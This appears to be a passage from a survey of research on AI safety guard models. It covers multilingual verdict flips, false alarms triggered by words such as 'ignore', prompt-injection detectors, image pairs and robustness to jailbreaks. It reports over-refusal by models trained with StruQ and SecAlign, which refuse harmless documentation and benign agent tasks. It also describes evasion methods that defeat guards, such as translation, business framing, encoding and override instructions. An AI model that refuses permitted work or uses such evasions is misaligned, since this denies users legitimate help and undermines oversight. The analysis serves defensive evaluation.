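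The confidence intervals treat the 589 agent records as independent, although those records share only 58 requests. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that the intervals are probably too narrow.

They had predicted that flips would concentrate on steps where the agent's history doesn't restate the request, since the guard then depends more on the request itself. The opposite happened for several guards. TS-Guard's adjusted flip rate was 4.1 points where the history restated the request and 2.4 where it didn't. They suggest that these guards detect a mismatch between the foreign-language request and its English restatement in the history. Other guards, including Nemotron 3.5 and AgentDoG, flipped more without a restatement, perhaps because they treat a foreign-language request as a sign of risk.

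If the mismatch explanation is right, the experiment partly creates the effect it measures. Keeping the history in English means that only the request's language changes, but an agent that receives a Turkish request might also write its notes in Turkish, and then there would be no mismatch.

### Rewording the request in English

A translation also changes a request's wording, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger needed to measure the effect of wording alone. They made six English versions of each request: one with typing errors, one written by a person, and four written by a language model in different styles.

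Averaged over the six versions, no general-purpose guard's flip rate exceeded its placebo rate by more than 1.4 points. Single versions sometimes had a larger effect. For example, a polite, wordy style raised Nemotron 3 Nano 4B's flip rate to 2.3 points above its placebo rate and lowered its false positive rate by 4.8 points. Among the guards built for agents, ShieldAgent averaged 3.5 points above its placebo rate and AgentDoG 1.8, but translation had at least twice as large an effect on both.

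Flip rates also count changes towards "safe" and "unsafe" alike, so they don't show direction. gpt-oss-120b's false positive rate was 3.2 to 5.6 points lower under all six rewordings than with the original requests, even though its flip rate stayed close to its placebo rate. Because this guard is so noisy, a chance difference in the original runs could produce the same pattern.

Rewording the request had little effect in LinguaGuardBench, but Pinneri and Louizos found that paraphrasing often flipped a guard's unsafe verdicts. They paraphrased the answer that the guard had to judge, whereas LinguaGuardBench changes only the background and keeps the judged action the same. A guard that relies mostly on the action and the agent's history should rarely change its verdict when the request is reworded. The two studies also count flips differently, as the previous chapter explained, and the LinguaGuardBench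 rates pool safe and unsafe steps.

Guards can miss far more when the text they judge is itself in another language. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated safe and unsafe queries directly in 13 language settings rather than translating them. Their simplest queries come in pairs that differ mainly in intent. The largest Qwen3Guard model caught 44% of the unsafe ones and flagged 6% of the safe ones. After the researchers disguised the unsafe queries as professional or official enquiries, the same model caught 4%. The smallest Llama Guard 3 model flagged 46% of the safe simple queries and 46% of the unsafe ones, so it didn't distinguish between them.

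Language is only one possible cause of these failures. Zhao and colleagues based their labels on rules from regional AI regulations, some of which cover matters that aren't on an ordinary guard's list of harms. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard accepts a policy as input and was given the relevant rule with each query. It caught 94% of the simple unsafe queries but also flagged 27% of the safe ones.

### A guard that did not use the request

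Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best results in LinguaGuardBench. It caught 97.7% of unsafe steps and flagged 1.2% of safe ones, and translation and rewording each changed at most one of its 3,660 verdicts (1,220 steps, three runs each). When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the user's request from the input, all 3,660 verdicts on the original steps stayed the same. Translating the request couldn't change Gemini's verdicts because the request wasn't affecting them.

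Ignoring the request did not hurt performance on this benchmark, where the agent's history contained enough evidence. The history repeated the request word for word in only 3 of the 1,220 steps, but it contained most of the request's main words in about 60% of all steps. Gemini might still use the request when it matters, but the benchmark can't test this because it has no pairs of steps in which the request alone decides the correct verdict.

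*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks on a to-do list. The list says to pay the electricity bill, so the agent should pay it. If the user had only asked what was on the list, the agent would read the same list, but a payment would be unauthorised. A guard that ignores the request and sees the same history and payment in both cases must give the same verdict, so it will get one of them wrong because of excess invariance.

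Task Shield, a defence by Jia and colleagues, uses a language model to list the goals in the user's request and score how much each instruction or action contributes to them. It intervenes when the total is zero. With GPT-4o as the agent, it cut the success rate of one common type of prompt injection from 47.7% to 2.1% and raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 50.1% to 69.8%. Part of the improvement may come from the feedback that Task Shield gives the agent, so these figures don't isolate the value of reading the request.

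Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, measured more directly how much accuracy a guard loses by ignoring an input. They wrote scenarios in which an agent tries to carry out an operation such as a refund. Each scenario has four versions with the same request, policy and operation but different evidence of permission. For example, a manager's delegation might still be active in one version and withdrawn in another. The operation is authorised in two versions and forbidden in the other two, so a guard that ignores the evidence gets exactly half of them right.

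Qwen3Guard allowed all 80 authorised operations in the test and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones, so 55% of its verdicts were correct. Jing and colleagues included it as a control because its developers designed it to recognise harmful content, not missing permission. Two other models, Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-safeguard, got all 160 right. On a harder set of 1,215 requests from real access-control software, Qwen3.5-27B was correct 99.1% of the time, but gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly denied 174 of the 767 permitted requests. Translating the evidence in these scenarios would test invariance and sensitivity together, because a guard could no longer pass by ignoring the evidence.

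### Assistants that are least safe in English

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, shows that safety doesn't always get worse as languages get rarer. The LinguaGuardBench results do fit that common belief, at least for small guards. The Stanford study measured whether chat assistants refuse harmful requests, so its results don't directly apply to separate guard models. Zhang, Patel and colleagues put 315 harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations (models with particular settings for how randomly they choose words), ten times each.

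Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers more often in English than in any other language. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Together, the Grok configurations answered unsafely 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often followed the expected pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

Many configurations share a model, so there are fewer than 22 independent cases. With one configuration per model, 6 of 16 were least safe in English, which is about the same proportion. All four DeepSeek configurations use a single model, which gave unsafe answers only about 3% of the time, so its differences between languages are small. On a second collection of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones.

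Misunderstanding of the prompts doesn't seem to explain why Grok appeared safer in rare languages. Zhang and colleagues found signs of misunderstanding in 2.2% of its answers. Excluding those changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than one point in each language, and the English rate stayed at least six points above those for Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They have no explanation for the reversal.

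To separate the possible causes of an unsafe answer, they borrowed item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate how able students are and how hard questions are. Their model of the probability that an assistant gives a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(*α*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)]).

The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The assistant's general ability to answer safely is *θ*, and *δ* adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is *β*. The language adds difficulty *γ* to every prompt and a further *τ* to this particular prompt. The higher a prompt's *α*, the more sharply it separates safer assistants from less safe ones. In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero.

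For example, if *α* = 1, *θ* = 1 and *β* = 0, the probability of a safe answer in English is σ(1), or about 73%. If the only difference in another language is a *τ* of 2, the probability falls to σ(−1), or about 27%. A count of unsafe answers would show the fall, but not whether the assistant was weaker in that language generally or had trouble with one prompt.

Some of the highest values of *τ* came from translation errors. In Bengali, a question about how to hot-wire a car became one about how to warm up a car, and only 43% of the answers to it counted as safe. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ* overall, but native speakers rated 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible.

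The English prompts had problems too. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how harmful each of the 315 prompts looked, and it rated 45 as mostly harmless or open to a harmless reading. One was a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. An assistant that refuses to answer it gets credit for safety, although the refusal is a false alarm.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a test that can expose such false alarms by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart in many languages. The test also compares plain translations with versions that use local groups, institutions and events. On one set of harmful prompts, the local versions made attacks less successful against five of seven leading open models but more successful against Apertus-8B. English results did not predict how safe a model was in other languages.

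## Trigger words and small changes of intent

A filter must also handle the opposite of translation, where two prompts share their alarming words but only one asks for something harmful.

Only some of the evidence on trigger words and small changes of intent comes from text filters that look for harmful requests. The test collections XSTest and PHTest were made for detecting such requests. NotInject, PIDS-Bench and two studies of defence training mainly concern prompt injection, introduced in the previous chapter. The two collections of matched pairs at the end of this chapter involve images.

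### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues built XSTest to find chat models that refuse too readily, and developers of guard models now use it too. It contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful prompts written as contrasts, so a model can't score well by passing everything or blocking everything.

*Safety Reconstructed* gives recent results for 13 guards at a threshold of 0.5. WildGuard had the best F1 on XSTest, 94.6, followed by the largest Qwen3Guard with 90.8. The largest ShieldGemma scored 41.2. The order of these three reverses on PHTest, where the version used contains only harmless prompts, such as one asking how to kill a mosquito. ShieldGemma passed 98% of the prompts, Qwen3Guard 80% and WildGuard 77%. ShieldGemma's low F1 on XSTest suggests that it passes harmless prompts because it flags few prompts of any kind. Llama Guard 3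 did reasonably well on both, with an F1 of 88.4 on XSTest and 95% of PHTest prompts passed.

The researchers also revealed each XSTest prompt to the guards a tenth at a time. Most guards' scores often jumped from low to nearly certain when a fragment such as "credit card details" appeared. Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of the text and measures whether it fills the gaps better on the assumption that the text is safe or that it is unsafe. Its scores rose more gradually, but its XSTest F1 of 88.8 was lower than WildGuard's.

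Alarming words in a prompt can also affect the verdict on a harmless answer. The researchers paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and asked the guards to judge only the answer. With the unsafe prompt, Qwen3Guard's rate of "unsafe" verdicts rose by 42 percentage points, WildGuard's by 31 and LLaDA-Guard's by 6. ShieldGemma's rate didn't change, probably because it has separate instructions for judging answers. An early version of HaloGuard 2.0 had the same fault (see the first chapter).

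### NotInject and PIGuard

NotInject applies the idea of XSTest to prompt injection. Its 339 prompts are all harmless, so any flag is a false alarm. Each prompt contains one, two or three words that are common in attacks, such as "ignore", with 113 prompts for each number of words.

Hao Li, Xiaogeng Liu and colleagues published it together with a detector now called PIGuard. To find trigger words without having to guess them beforehand, they train the detector in the usual way and then feed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so if the detector flags a token, it has wrongly learned to treat that token as a sign of attack. A language model then writes harmless prompts containing the flagged tokens, and they retrain the detector from scratch with these prompts included.

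In the paper's tests, PIGuard let through 87.3% of the harmless NotInject prompts and caught 77.4% of attacks. ProtectAIv2, the best earlier detector with open weights, let through 56.6% and caught 48.6%. The two were about equal on other harmless prompts. PIGuard also had different training data, so this comparison doesn't show how much of its improvement on both measures came from the second round of training.

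Newer guards seldom flag the benign prompts in NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* reports that, on the prompts with three trigger words, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none, Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.9%, NemoGuard 1.8%, WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 2.7%, and Qwen3Guard 3.5%. Granite Guardian flagged the most, at 10.6%. But all of these guards detect harmful content, so their low rates don't show whether they would catch an injection.

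### Adding and removing trigger words

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) reports that inserting one trigger word raises refusals by 40–50%, both in separate detectors and in models trained to resist injection. It also reports that a neutral technical word has no such effect. The published figures don't support so strong a claim. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each detector flagged.

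| Detector | Ordinary prompts | NotInject, three trigger words | Same NotInject prompts, trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The claim of 40–50% seems to come from comparing the first two columns of figures. The two columns cover different prompts, and the NotInject prompts each have three trigger words rather than one. Even in that comparison, only ProtectAIv2 and LakeraGuard show a gap that large.

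The last column is a fairer test because it uses the same prompts. Removing the trigger words lowered ProtectAIv2's rate by 30 points, LakeraGuard's by 11 and Deepset's by only 1. LakeraGuard still flagged almost half of the prompts without their trigger words, about five times its rate on ordinary prompts. It must be reacting to something else in the flagged prompts, perhaps their subject. Li and colleagues give no figures for the neutral words.

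The trained models were versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained with StruQ or SecAlign, which teach a model not to obey instructions hidden in the data it reads. Li and colleagues asked each model whether a prompt was an injection. The share of prompts flagged rose most for Llama 3 with SecAlign, by 16 points from ordinary prompts to NotInject. It rose by 5 points for Llama 3 without any defence. Mistral with SecAlign flagged none of the NotInject prompts.

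Moving a harmless question had a much larger effect. When a prompt contained two exam questions, Llama 3 with StruQ failed to answer the first 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. However, the second question was in the part of the prompt reserved for untrusted data, where StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions, so the model may have been doing what its developers intended. Position still seems to matter, because Mistral with StruQ left 62% of the second questions unanswered even though its prompts had no such division.

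### How training can worsen both errors

*The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, March 2026) tested StruQ and SecAlign on 289 attacks and 61 harmless pieces of technical documentation, counting a refusal as a detection. Both methods change the main model through training instead of adding a filter, so the results are only indirect evidence about filters.

| Model | Attacks refused | Harmless documents refused |
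|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no defence | 82.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B with StruQ | 37.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B with SecAlign | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no defence | 12.8% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B with StruQ | 18.0% | 54.5% |
| Mistral 7B with SecAlign | 6.6% | 36.1% |

Moving a threshold can't produce the Llama results, because it never makes both errors more common. Training can, if it replaces a good rule with a worse one. Suppose that 95% of the attacks in a training set contain "ignore" or "override", but only 5% of the harmless prompts do. A model that refuses every prompt with one of these words is right 95% of the time in training. Suppose also that after deployment, only 30% of attacks contain the words, because attackers disguise them, while 60% of software manuals do. The same rule now catches 30% of attacks and refuses 60% of manuals. If the model had caught 80% of attacks before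 training by judging what was requested, training has made both errors more common.

Li and Zhao give this explanation, and the false alarms fit it. Llama with StruQ refused about 70% of the documents, whether or not they concerned security. For example, it refused a note on how to ignore spaces when comparing two files. Llama with SecAlign refused only 1 of 30 general documents but 14 of 31 about security, so it apparently reacts to trigger words mainly when the subject is security.

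The size of the drop in detection is much less reliable, because Li and Zhao partly chose the test prompts to produce it. They selected 160 of the 289 attacks because an undefended model had refused them and a defended one had not. The other 129 had already bypassed several defended models. The harmless documents were also meant to expose false alarms. Li and Zhao acknowledge that the test set shows what kinds of failure occur but can't be used to estimate how well the defences work overall.

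Li and Zhao seem to have tested Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, on the full set of 1,000 prompts they started from. It refused 68.0% of attacks, compared with 79.6% for the undefended model, and its false positive rate was 0.2%, compared with 0.6%. The fall in detection may come from the set-up, because the attacks arrived as the user's own request, which SecAlign trains a model to trust. When Li and Zhao put the attacks in the part of the input reserved for untrusted data, the defended model refused 79.6%, and its false positive rate was 3.6%.

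Trigger words don't explain all false refusals. In 97 harmless tasks for AI agents, models with the original SecAlign refused to take the first step 46–47% of the time, before reading any outside text. The undefended models refused at most 1% of the time.

### PIDS-Bench and the limits of adding harmless examples

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) compared seven injection detectors that work as filters, three they trained themselves and four existing ones. The most accurate, a version of the small language model DeBERTa, had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test prompts. Shire and Kim then tested it on harmless prompts about subjects such as security and the instructions given to AI systems. It flagged 31% of the 872 prompts they took from public collections and 48% of the 600 they wrote to imitate the language of attacks.

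Label errors can't explain this. A second person independently relabelled 200 of the prompts, and the two annotators disagreed about whether a prompt was harmless in only one case.

Choosing another threshold didn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim looked for one that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. None of their three detectors had such a threshold in any training run. DeBERTa's lowest possible rate averaged 23%. In the run they examined, it gave about a third of the harmless prompts a score of 0.9 or more, so a slightly higher threshold would still flag them.

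These prompts are deliberately difficult, and DeBERTa flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. But Shire and Kim calculate that even at that rate, only 7% of DeBERTa's flags will be correct if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack.

They then added 419 hard harmless examples to the training data of DeBERTa and of DistilBERT, a smaller model. PIGuard's second round of training is similar, but its examples are chosen automatically.

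| | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written harmless prompts flagged | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| Public harmless prompts flagged | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| F1 on ordinary prompts | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| F1 on specialised subjects | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.889 | 0.862 |

The added examples almost eliminated false alarms on similar prompts but barely reduced them on prompts from public collections. DistilBERT's improvement on the public prompts varied so much between training runs that it may be due to chance. The added examples also slightly reduced accuracy on medical, legal, financial and programming text. Using 419 examples worked no better on the public prompts than using 100, so adding more of the same kind would probably not help. Shire and Kim didn't try adding harmless examples from public collections,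 which is the obvious next step.

This result also makes a good NotInject score less reassuring. A language model wrote the NotInject prompts around trigger words, and PIGuard was trained on prompts made in much the same way. According to Shire and Kim, the paper that introduced NotInject warned that the benchmark may underestimate false alarms on realistic prompts.

Formatting caused even more false alarms than subject matter. Shire and Kim made three versions of each of 333 difficult harmless prompts: one wrapped in JSON, a data-exchange format, one padded with other text, and one preceded by an official-sounding instruction. Their detectors flagged 78–81% of these versions, compared with 38–47% of the collection that the prompts came from. Wrapping a prompt in JSON doesn't change what it asks for, so this is clearly excess sensitivity. The added instruction is a less clear case, because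 it could change the true label of a borderline prompt, and no independent annotators checked whether it did.

Disguised spelling had little effect on the three detectors, which caught 97–99% of attacks written with look-alike letters, digits in place of letters or invisible characters. But their training data contained the same tricks, so the test doesn't show how they would handle a new one. The subject of a text could matter more than its spelling. DistilBERT caught only 44% of attacks phrased in programming terms, and it flagged 25% of harmless legal texts.

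General-purpose guards had fewer false alarms on the difficult prompts but missed most attacks. The smallest Llama Guard 3 flagged 18% of those prompts and PromptGuard 2 flagged 15%, but they caught only 42% and 37% of ordinary injections. A guard can have a low false alarm rate on trigger words because it doesn't detect injections well.

### Images that differ in one feature

A false alarm on a harmless prompt can show that a filter reacts to vocabulary, but testing whether it detects a change in intent when everything else stays the same requires matched pairs. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) made 1,510 pairs of images, each with one safe and one unsafe image that differ in a single safety-relevant feature. The pairs resemble the contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues wrote for text.

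The unsafe images come from LlavaGuard, an earlier collection that includes a written safety policy and an explanation of why each image breaks it. GPT-4o uses that explanation to write a short instruction for removing the unsafe feature, such as an insulting gesture. An image editor follows the instruction four times with different random settings. GPT-4o then answers roughly five yes-or-no questions about each result, covering what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. If all four versions fail, the process starts again with a new instruction, up to three times in all. This check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers then reviewed the rest and rejected 23% of them.

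Eight models that read both images and text then judged each image separately against the policy. None was a dedicated safety classifier, and all date from 2025 or earlier. Their accuracy ranged from 58% to 73%, and each scored lower than on a balanced sample of LlavaGuard. Helbling and colleagues report a drop of about 5 points, but the drops they list average 3.3. The table shows four of the models, with false alarm rates calculated from the published accuracy and the share of unsafe images caught.

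| Model | Unsafe images caught, LlavaGuard | Unsafe images caught, SafetyPairs | Safe images flagged, LlavaGuard | Safe images flagged, SafetyPairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 39% | 10% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 64% | 19% | 18% |
| InternVL3 14B | 32% | 21% | 7% | 5% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 51% | 44% | 17% | 9% |

Small unsafe details probably explain the drop in the table better than Helbling and colleagues' conclusion that near-identical pairs are harder to classify. Almost the whole drop comes from missed unsafe images, which are unedited LlavaGuard pictures. If the edited images had misled the models, the models should have flagged more of the safe ones, but GPT-4o was the only one of the eight whose false alarm rate rose by more than a point. The process of making the pairs probably favours pictures whose unsafe detail is small enough to edit out, and such details are easy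 to miss whether or not the picture is paired with an edited version.

The models showed a lot of excess invariance on these pairs. Their most common error was to call both images safe. GPT-4o's error rates imply that it did so in 48–61% of pairs and judged both images correctly in 26–39%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Part of the problem may be how a model represents an image before judging it, because LLaVA 1.5 made more mistakes on pairs that its image encoder represented as more similar.

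Helbling and colleagues also used the pairs for training. They took 2 to 32 examples per class, added edited safe versions of the unsafe images, and trained very simple classifiers on the output of existing image encoders. These classifiers did better on unseen LlavaGuard images than classifiers trained without the edited versions.

That is encouraging for anyone with few examples, but it doesn't show that the classifiers became more sensitive to small changes, because the test images weren't pairs. The edited images may also have helped just by making the training set larger. Kaushik and colleagues, who worked with film reviews, avoided that problem by comparing training sets of equal size. Every edited image in SafetyPairs is safe, so a classifier could also learn to treat traces of the editing software as a sign of safety.

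### When only the combination is unsafe

In SafetyPairs, the unsafe feature is visible in one image. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues, 2026) introduces SSU-Bench, a collection in which neither the image nor the prompt is unsafe alone. For a picture of a railing at the edge of a drop, asking whether one can stand behind the railing is safe, but asking whether one can stand beyond it is not. SSU-Bench has 57 pairs like this, where one word or number in the prompt changes, and 60 where only the image changes. In one of those 60, a user asks whether they can serve the food in the picture to someone with a peanut allergy.

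Two people judged every image and prompt on its own and then in combination. The researchers kept a pair only if both people agreed that the parts were harmless and that just one combination was unsafe. A filter that reads only the prompt gets one member of every image pair wrong.

Three general models, instructed to act as safety classifiers, did better than that but not well. Qwen2.5-VL-32B and Gemma 3 12B each judged both members correctly in 25 of the 60 image pairs. InternVL3 8B did so in 15, the number expected from guessing. Of the 57 pairs with edited prompts, Qwen got at least 36 right, Gemma at least 26 and InternVL3 at least 32. The true numbers may be higher because the researchers counted only pairs whose prompts differed by exactly one token after processing.

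These results don't translate directly into error rates for a filter. "Unsafe" here often means that the action would endanger the person asking, so a filter could reasonably pass the question about standing beyond the railing and leave the assistant to answer no. Also, 46 of the 60 image pairs differ by more than the small edit, because the editing software made other changes.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues mainly studied where a model forms its verdict. For pairs the model judged correctly, they copied part of its internal state from the safe case into the unsafe one. In the early layers, copying the state at the changed word or image region shifted the verdict towards "safe". In later layers this stopped working, and they had to copy the state at the last input token, just before the model answers.

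They also used the state at that last token to predict verdicts on all the pairs, including those the models got wrong. From the layer where copying this state became effective, it predicted a model's own verdict on the image pairs almost perfectly, but it was much worse at predicting the correct verdict. A score derived from it ranked a randomly chosen safe case and a randomly chosen unsafe case in the right order only about 75–82% of the time. Information about the correct verdict may exist elsewhere in the model, but much of it seems not to reach the point where the model decides.

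## Guard models tested on unfamiliar jailbreaks

A jailbreak disguises a harmful request without changing its intent, for example by setting it in a story, presenting it as office work or writing it in code. This is the reverse of the matched pairs in the previous chapter, which change the intent but keep the vocabulary. A guard that flags the plain request should also flag the disguised one, even if the disguise never appeared in its training data.

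*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten freely downloadable guards on 1,445 English prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections: 100 plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench, 700 jailbreaks, and 500 harmless prompts from ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new. Young counts 135 of these as harmful, and more than half of those 135 present the request as business or research.

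The first two columns of figures in the table cover all 1,445 prompts. The last two, calculated from Young's published accuracies, give a range for the new prompts because the paper doesn't report how each guard handled the ten harmless ones.

| Guard | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Public harmful prompts caught | New harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 18% | 9% | 90% | 29–36% |
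| WildGuard 7B | 22% | 8% | 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 23% | 12% | 82% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 42% | 36% | 59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 50% | 34% | 50% | 46–53% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 55% | 6% | 48% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 55% | 10% | 49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 68% | 4% | 33% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 78% | 3% | 22% | 19–27% |
| Llama Guard 7B, community version | 96% | 1% | not reported | not reported |

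No guard had low rates of both misses and false positives. The two larger Llama Guard models missed 78% and 96% of the harmful prompts and flagged almost none of the harmless ones, while the smallest made both errors often. Retuning their thresholds (see the calibration methods in the chapter on paraphrased text) might reduce misses but add false positives. Young's results can't be used to test this because they include only the guards' written verdicts. The false positive rates were measured on easy material, since nearly all the harmless prompts were everyday conversation.

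*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 8B caught 98% of the plain harmful requests in JailbreakBench but only 31% of the prompts in JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks from the web. Some of the misses may result from the guard's policy, because a jailbreak can tell a model to drop its rules without asking for anything harmful, and a guard designed to detect harmful content might reasonably allow such a prompt.

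Some of the errors in the table were outputs with no readable verdict. This probably explains why the table shows Granite Guardian 3.2 letting through 50% of harmful prompts, while the paper's text gives 12.5%. Granite Guardian 3.2 answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11% of cases, and Nemotron did so in 14%. A few of those answers contained the harmful material that the guard should have blocked. Whether such an output lets an attack through depends on what the surrounding software does when it can't find a verdict.

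### What the drop on new prompts shows

Young reports that every guard became less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, and Llama Guard 3 8B's from 51.1% to 24.8%. But 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that passes nearly everything therefore gets about 500 harmless prompts right on the public set and about ten on the new one.

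Looking only at harmful prompts removes this effect. Llama Guard 3 8B caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point drop in accuracy comes almost entirely from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard, however, caught about 90% of the public harmful prompts but only about a third of the new ones. The shares caught by WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 also fell sharply.

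Young suggests that Qwen3Guard's training data may have included the public prompts, but acknowledges that the comparison can't prove it. The guard could also have learned surface patterns, such as blunt requests for malware or the stock phrases of well-known jailbreaks, without having seen the public prompts themselves. Or the new prompts could be harder because they avoid openly harmful words, in which case even a guard that had memorised nothing might catch fewer of them.

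Some of the labels are doubtful too. Young's examples of harmful new prompts include a customer's request for a late refund because a grandmother has died, and a request to describe how a company would detect a disinformation campaign. The set also seems to label as harmful a question about which household chemicals never to mix. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guard that allows these prompts could be following a reasonable policy.

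To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could reword the public requests while keeping them just as blunt. If a guard caught the originals but missed the rewordings, it would probably have memorised the prompts or their wording. The researcher could then put the same requests into a business setting and add harmless requests in that setting, to identify a guard that flags every mention of a security audit. Young's new set has only ten harmless prompts, which is too few for this check.

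A guard model whose accuracy drops only slightly may still perform poorly. Young recommends considering Granite Guardian 3.2 where new attacks are likely, because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. But it correctly classified only about half of the harmful prompts in either set, and about two-thirds of the harmless ones.

Young also gave five of the guards their instructions in seven different formats. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one point. Young takes this as evidence that Qwen3Guard understands what makes a request harmful, but Qwen3Guard also had the largest drop on new prompts. A guard can therefore be insensitive to instruction format and still depend on how a harmful request looks.

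### TRACE and encoded requests

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on prompts, answers and reasoning traces, which are the notes a model writes while working towards an answer. A trace can contain harmful instructions even when the answer is a refusal. The 1,993 prompts were in English and Chinese. The harmful ones came from S-Eval, which disguises requests in ten ways, and the harmless ones came from WildChat. Four models, two of them altered so that they seldom refuse, produced the traces and answers. Three other models labelled everything by majority vote, and their labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 1,000.

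| Text judged | Average F1 of the 18 guards | Best guard | Its F1 | Harmful texts it missed | Harmless texts it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 75.8 | PolyGuard 8B | 91.2 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 66.3 | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 84.3 | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| Answer | 70.5 | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 86.1 | 10.6% | 14.8% |

YuFeng-XGuard, like Qwen3Guard, comes from Alibaba. Larger guards usually did better than smaller ones from the same family, whereas Young had found the reverse for Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. The smaller Llama Guard 3 model caught more harmful prompts in Young's test partly because it flagged more prompts of every kind.

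The ten disguises include fiction and role-play, instructions meant to override a model's rules, requests hidden inside code or another task, and text in a cipher or another encoding. Encoded text was the hardest to handle at every stage. PolyGuard 8B's F1 on prompts was 91.2 overall but 4.6 on encoded ones, and WildGuard's was 86.4 overall but 0 on encoded ones. Llama Guard 3 8B had the highest F1 on encoded prompts, at 55.0.

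Both sizes of ShieldGemma had an F1 score of exactly 47.3 on encoded prompts, and their scores matched on the traces and answers that followed. They were probably flagging everything. A guard that does so catches every harmful prompt, and the share of its flags that are correct equals *p*, the share of prompts labelled harmful, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). Only four of the other 16 guards beat 47.3, so most did worse on encoded prompts than a guard that flags everything.

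An F1 of 47.3 also implies that *p* is about 31%, which is surprisingly low if the encoded prompts all came from a collection of harmful requests. The labelling models may have failed to decode many of them, in which case the benchmark would penalise a guard that read such a prompt correctly. The scores on encoded text are therefore less reliable than the overall results.

TRACE is also limited as a test of invariance because its disguised prompts come from the harmful collection, while its harmless prompts are ordinary conversation. A guard could score well by treating any strange format as harmful, and the false positive rates wouldn't reveal it.

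Wu and colleagues also checked whether the guards that explain their verdicts point to the right passages. The best explanations scored about 15 out of 100 for word overlap with the passages that the labelling models had quoted. The score penalises explanations in the guard's own words, so a low score doesn't show that the guards reached their verdicts for the wrong reasons.

### Who made the refusal

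Young tested guards alone, as did Wu and colleagues. In a complete system, the main model can also refuse, so the guard may contribute little to a low rate of successful attacks. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the guard's blocks from the main model's refusals. When their guard blocks a prompt, it returns a fixed message and the main model never sees the prompt. They counted those messages by exact match and used another model to identify refusals among the remaining answers. The guard's share is its blocks divided by the total of blocks and model refusals. With 28 blocks and 34 model refusals, for example, the share is 28/62, or 45%.

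In one test, WildGuard screened requests to two models that read images and text, InternVL3 8B and Pixtral 12B, with 100 harmful requests in each setting.

| What the guard read | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the model | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
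| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

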